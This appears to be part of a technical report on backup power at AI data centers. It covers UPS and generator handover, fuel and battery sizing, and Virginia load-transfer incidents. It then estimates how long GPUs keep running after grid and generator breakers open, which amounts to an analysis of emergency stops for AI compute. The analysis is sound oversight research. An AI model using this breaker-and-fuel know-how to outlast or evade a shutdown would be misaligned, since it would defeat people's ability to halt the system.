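Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes the handover to backup power in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. An electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, and the UPS begins supplying the servers from its batteries. A signal then goes out to start the generators, and the servers keep working throughout.

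The batteries may be in large central units or in the server racks. NERC's *Incident Review* gives typical sizes of 2 to 5 MW for a central unit and 3 to 4 kW for a rack unit. A gigawatt of servers would need 200 to 500 central units or at least 250,000 rack units, so nobody could turn off all the batteries with one switch.

Some sites use a flywheel instead. It keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine can drive it through a clutch. The engine usually has only seconds to start and take over before the flywheel slows too far.

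Batteries allow more time. NERC describes them as lasting long enough to start a backup generator, but doesn't specify how long the batteries last or how long the generator takes to start. Emergency diesel generators can typically start and accept load in 10 to 15 seconds. A building with many generators may need up to a minute because the generators must synchronize before sharing the load.

Automatic switchgear then disconnects the building from the dead grid circuit before connecting it to the generators, so that the generators cannot feed power back toward the grid. The UPS shifts the servers onto the generators gradually, because a sudden full load could stall the engines.

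Cooling usually recovers last. Large chillers often have no battery supply, so they stop when the grid connection opens and may need several minutes to restart on generator power. In slides on lessons from NERC's reviews, PJM (2026) calls for better coordination of how cooling equipment gets through disturbances.

AI servers leave less time to restore cooling than ordinary servers because they produce so much heat in a small space. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an announcement about its Fairwater AI data centers, gives about 140 kW per rack. The heat from one such rack would warm 100 liters of still water by about 20°C a minute. Designers can put the pumps on battery power or keep a reserve of cold water. If cooling doesn't recover in time, the servers shut themselves down to avoid damage, even though they still have electricity.

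| Time after the grid breaker opens | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 17 milliseconds | The UPS takes over the servers | Power Magazine |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Generators start and switchgear transfers the load | Typical design |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Chillers restart and cooling recovers | Typical design |
| 5 minutes | Batteries run out, if the generators have not started | Assumed battery size |

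### Batteries and fuel for a gigawatt

The batteries only have to cover the gap before the generators take over, but at this scale even a short gap takes a lot of energy. For five minutes at 1 GW, the campus needs

1,000 MW × 5/60 of an hour ≈ 83 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Batteries lose capacity as they age. To deliver 83 MWh after losing a fifth of their capacity, they would need to hold about 104 MWh when new. Leaving the chillers off the batteries reduces the requirement. If cooling used 200 MW of the gigawatt, running the other 800 MW for five minutes would take 67 MWh instead of 83 MWh.

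Diesel generators produce roughly 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of fuel. For the whole campus, that means

1,000,000 kW / 14 kWh per gallon ≈ 71,000 gallons an hour.

Running the campus on generators for a day would take about 1.7 million gallons of fuel. If each generator produced 2.5 MW, the campus would need 400 of them, not counting spares, and each would need a tank of about 4,300 gallons to run for 24 hours. After that, the campus would need about eight 9,000-gallon tanker trucks of fuel an hour.

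The operator can make the fuel last longer by computing less. At 250 MW, the same tanks would last about four days. If the generators failed, cutting the load to a quarter would extend battery life from 5 minutes at full load to about 20.

Four hundred generators is a large number for one campus, but the industry already buys them in the thousands. Virginia's regulators have authorized more than 8,000 diesel generators at data centers in recent years, according to state figures that POLITICO reported and Mediafax's *„Suntem terminați”* relayed. Air permits often limit how many hours a year such generators may run. An operator could physically run the generators past these legal limits, and a federal emergency order can lift the limits.

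### Three transfers to backup in Virginia

The best account of the July 2024 event is NERC's review. PJM gives a short account of the February 2025 event, and *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (alchristie) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on it. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's timeline for the latest event and preliminary findings from the utility, Dominion Energy.

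| Date | Trigger | Load that moved to backup | Time off the grid | How the load returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | A failed lightning arrester caused six faults on a 230 kV line | About 1,500 MW, at about 70 data centers | Hours, for about 1,260 MW | By hand at many sites |
| February 17, 2025 | A high-voltage line malfunctioned | About 1,500 MW, at about 40 data centers | Not published | Not published |
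| July 22, 2026 | A conductor on a 230 kV line pulled loose | About 3,800 MW | Up to 30 minutes | Customers moved it back; method not published |

During the brief faults in July 2024, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. A battery UPS would normally have carried the servers through a dip and returned them to the grid almost at once, but many sites also had controls that counted the dips. These controls typically move the load to backup power after three dips within a minute and keep it there until someone switches it back. NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach.

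Most of the lasting load loss happened during the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Sites with a flywheel UPS also typically need someone to return them to the grid by hand. Together, the data centers ran on backup power for hours at the scale a gigawatt campus with full backup would need, but they had the advantage of spreading the load over many separate sites. The 1,500 MW that moved off the grid averages about 21 MW for each of the 70 data centers. At 14 kWh per gallon, running 1,260 MW on diesel would take 90,000 gallons an hour.

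Fewer details are available about the February 2025 event. The Wall Street Journal reported that the data centers switched to backup simultaneously when the line malfunctioned. It said that data centers in general stay off the grid until power quality stabilizes, but did not say how long this event lasted.

The July 2026 event began at 7:56 am, when part of a conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve holding it. Dominion identified the apparent cause as overheating from improperly tightened bolts. The utility's relays and breakers cleared each fault in two or three cycles, but automatic reclosing repeatedly re-energized the damaged line. About 24 seconds after the first fault, 2,970 MW of load moved to backup. Losing so much load raised the grid voltage, and another 1,099 MW moved to backup 67 seconds later.

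Those two figures add up to more than the 3,800 MW total, probably because some load returned between the two measurements or because they covered different areas. Dominion's timeline shows four faults before the first large transfer, enough to trigger a three-dip rule. PJM attributes the transfer more generally to how data centers respond to voltage disturbances, and neither company has said that controls that count dips caused it.

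Frequency and voltage rose on the grid after the 2024 and 2026 transfers, and operators brought both back to normal without a wider outage.

In Virginia in July 2024 and July 2026, data centers' own equipment moved them to backup power while a usable grid supply remained nearby. NERC found that utility equipment disconnected none of the load in the 2024 event, and Dominion describes the loads in the 2026 event as transferring while still energized. Colgan and colleagues cite both events as evidence that on-site power can keep data centers running after their grid connection is "severed," but that word is too strong for what happened. If a utility opened the breakers to a campus, a building whose generators failed would have no grid supply to return to.

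The events are still strong evidence that the automatic transfer works. They are weaker evidence that computing continued reliably, because a data hall that has crashed looks the same in grid measurements as one running on diesel. NERC based its finding that the load moved to backup systems on discussions with data center owners, and none of the published accounts reports how many servers stopped.

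New rules may make transfers to backup power rarer. PJM expects NERC to set minimum ride-through requirements for data centers in 2027, but sites would still keep the batteries and generators that take over when grid power is lost.

### Why a training hall may have no backup

A data center that handles payments or hospital records needs backup power because its users lose service as soon as the servers stop. If a training run stops, no users are waiting on it, and the developer loses time and some computing work, then resumes from a saved copy. Leaving out batteries and generators saves money and lets the data center open sooner, which may be worth more than avoiding a few interruptions a year.

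Microsoft chose to omit the usual power protections for the GPU fleet at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. It said in November 2025 that highly available grid power lets it "forgo" them, and gave on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution as examples. Dual-corded distribution gives each server two separate power feeds. Without the second feed, someone could stop a group of GPUs by disconnecting their only supply.

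Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability at the usual cost of 99.9 percent. Even 99.9 percent availability means less than nine hours of downtime a year. A long deliberate disconnection would exceed that, but Microsoft chose the site to cope with ordinary grid failures.

Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs at the Atlanta site, although the company also uses the Fairwater design in Wisconsin. Lockwood notes that the storage and non-GPU computers at the Wisconsin site occupy a separate building. Microsoft has not said whether that building, the network equipment or the cooling pumps have backup power. If they do, much of the site could stay on after every GPU had stopped. No public inspection report or electrical diagram confirms the company's account.

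Microsoft describes one form of on-site energy storage at Fairwater, which smooths the rapid swings in power consumption caused by large training jobs. In its announcement, Microsoft does not specify the storage's size or any role for it in an outage. Storage built for this purpose might supply the GPUs for a few seconds if its controls allowed it.

The site has 321 MW of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which makes it about a third the size of the gigawatt campus used in these examples. It still shows that a major company is willing to run hundreds of megawatts of GPUs without backup. Cryptocurrency miners do the same with less valuable work. The CIGRE US National Committee (2025), part of an international association of power engineers, describes them as having no backup generation and no UPS.

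Other AI companies may not do the same. Operators have more reason to pay for backup in halls that serve users' requests, and the same hall may be used for training at one time and for serving requests at another. Microsoft says it designed Fairwater for several kinds of AI work.

### What a training run loses

During training, the GPUs' memory holds the current version of the model and the optimizer state, a set of running averages used to calculate the next changes to the model. This memory needs power to keep its contents, so a sudden outage erases both.

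A checkpoint is a copy of a training run's state, saved on storage that keeps its data without power. It normally includes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data. After an outage, the developer loads the latest complete checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved.

If a developer saves a checkpoint every T minutes and the power can fail at any moment, the average loss is T/2 minutes of work. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, that is 15 minutes, or 25,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting takes more time, because staff have to restore cooling, check for failed machines and reload the model before training can continue.

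Backup power can avoid most of the loss. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters would be about 14 terabytes, at about 14 bytes per parameter including the optimizer state. Storage writing one terabyte a second would save it in about 14 seconds, well within five minutes of battery power. At a site with no backup, the GPUs would stop before they could save anything. An outage could also interrupt a save already under way, so developers keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete.

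Some training systems also keep recent copies in the memory of neighboring machines to speed recovery when a single server fails. A power cut to the whole site would erase those copies too.

Cutting power to only part of a cluster can stop the whole training run. The GPUs exchange results at every training step, and if half of them lose power, the others normally cannot finish the step. The developer could restart from a checkpoint on the machines that still had power, but training would be slower.

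A training run may also span several campuses. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting a single training job. Losing one site could interrupt the job at all of them, but the developer could resume it on the remaining machines from a checkpoint stored at another site.

An outage destroys less work when a model is answering users, because its parameters don't change as it runs and the operator can reload them from storage. Requests in progress would fail, and an AI agent partway through a task would lose any unsaved work.

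### Stopping times at three model sites

The table compares three 1 GW campuses. As in the earlier estimate, the utility has approved instructions ready and can open the breakers in a few minutes. The campus with full backup has enough battery power for five minutes and enough diesel for 24 hours. The campus with permanent generation has a gas plant that can carry the whole load without the grid.

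| Campus | How long the GPUs run after the breakers open | Total time from the decision | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup for the GPUs | About 20 milliseconds | A few minutes | On-site storage might add seconds |
| Full backup | 24 hours | About 24 hours | 5 minutes if no generator starts; days with less load or more fuel |
| Permanent on-site generation | As long as the plant has gas and keeps working | No stop from opening the grid breakers alone | Someone stops the plant or opens its breakers |

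Prepared instructions and remote control greatly shorten the stop at the campus without backup, where opening the breakers takes almost all of the time. At the campus with full backup, saving half an hour in the control room would shorten the stop by about 2 percent. The same saving would make no difference at the campus with permanent generation.

For the same reason, cutting the grid supply is a poor emergency stop at a campus with full backup if the operator wants to keep computing. Twenty-four hours gives the operator enough time to arrange fuel deliveries, copy checkpoints elsewhere or ask a court to restore the supply. If the operator wants to stop its own servers, its staff can turn off the generators and avoid most of that wait.

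### Abilene's partial supply

Stargate Abilene falls between these cases. Its gas plant has a reported capacity of 300 MW, against 1.2 GW for the full campus. The plant alone could therefore supply at most

300 / 1,200 = 25 percent of the load.

Using the 360 MW figure from the permit documents would raise this share to 30 percent. If the campus's eight buildings used equal amounts of power, 300 MW would run two of them. The 62 diesel generators in the site's permits, at an illustrative 3 MW each, could add 186 MW, or about another 15 percent, while their fuel lasted.

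The gas plant also has to be able to run islanded, with no live connection to the grid. Crusoe used it alongside grid power in 2026, but that does not show it can operate alone. Without the grid, which normally holds the frequency steady, the plant's own controls have to match generation to load continuously.

The change would be violent at full load. Suppose the grid is supplying 900 MW and the plant 300 MW when the breakers open. Unless 900 MW of load disappears almost immediately, the turbines slow down at an initial rate of

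60 × ΔP / (2 × H × S) = 60 × 900 / (2 × 4 × 300) ≈ 22 Hz per second,

where ΔP is the missing power in megawatts, S is the plant's rating, treated here as 300 megavolt-amperes, and H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, expressed as seconds of full output. An H of 4 seconds is illustrative. At that rate, frequency would fall from 60 Hz to 57 Hz in a little over a tenth of a second, and the plant's relays would probably shut it down.

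Battery systems could help by taking the servers off the failing supply within one cycle. The plant's controls would then have to cope with too little load instead of too much, and add buildings back in steps until the load reached 300 MW. Public records don't show whether Crusoe has installed controls that can do this. Without them, the plant might trip along with the grid supply and need a restart before it could power anything.

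Even if islanding worked, about three-quarters of the computing would stop when its batteries ran out, or immediately if it had none. The operator could choose which buildings to keep on. A training run spread across the whole campus would stop, but a smaller job or a model serving users could continue in the buildings that still had power.

### Opening the generator breakers

Cutting power to the computers still running means disconnecting the generators as well. Each generator normally has its own breaker, and a plant may also have larger breakers that connect groups of generators to the campus. Opening these shared breakers is quicker, but it cuts the power only if the generators have no other path to the load.

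If the generators had only individual breakers, the time needed to disconnect them all would depend on how many there were. Assuming 15 seconds per breaker from a control room, one person would need about 2.5 minutes for Abilene's 10 gas turbines and 9 minutes for the 35 at GW Ranch. The 620 gas engines planned for Stargate Frontier would take more than two and a half hours. A real plant would almost certainly have shared breakers or a common shutdown control, so an operator should not need to disconnect each engine separately.

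The company that runs the plant normally controls these breakers. At Project Kilby, that would probably be Chevron's subsidiary. At Stargate Frontier, it might be VoltaGrid, which holds the permit for the engines. Crusoe built the plant at Abilene, but public records do not show who has operating control of its breakers. Amazon and Pacifico Energy have not said who will have operating control at GW Ranch.

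The utility may have no control over the breakers between the plant and the data centers. In Texas, instructions about those breakers go through the company that schedules power for the site.

The data center operator or a contractor usually controls the backup diesel generators. These start automatically when the grid breakers open, so staff who want a complete stop should first switch the generator controls from automatic to off. If staff open one generator's breaker while the others remain in automatic mode, the switchgear may shift its load to the others.

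Once the grid breakers are open and the generators are off, the servers run on batteries for a few more minutes. Staff can cut power sooner by opening the output breakers on each UPS. If the batteries are in the racks, staff may have to shut down each rack or wait for the batteries to run out.

People working on the high-voltage equipment also need to be sure that the generators cannot energize it. During the July 2026 event in Virginia, one data center fed current back into the faulted line on three attempts, according to the Dominion findings in Wharton's presentation. Dominion has not said whether the current came from the site's own generators or through another grid connection. Locking open both the generator breakers and the grid-side disconnect switches protects crews from current from the plant and the grid.
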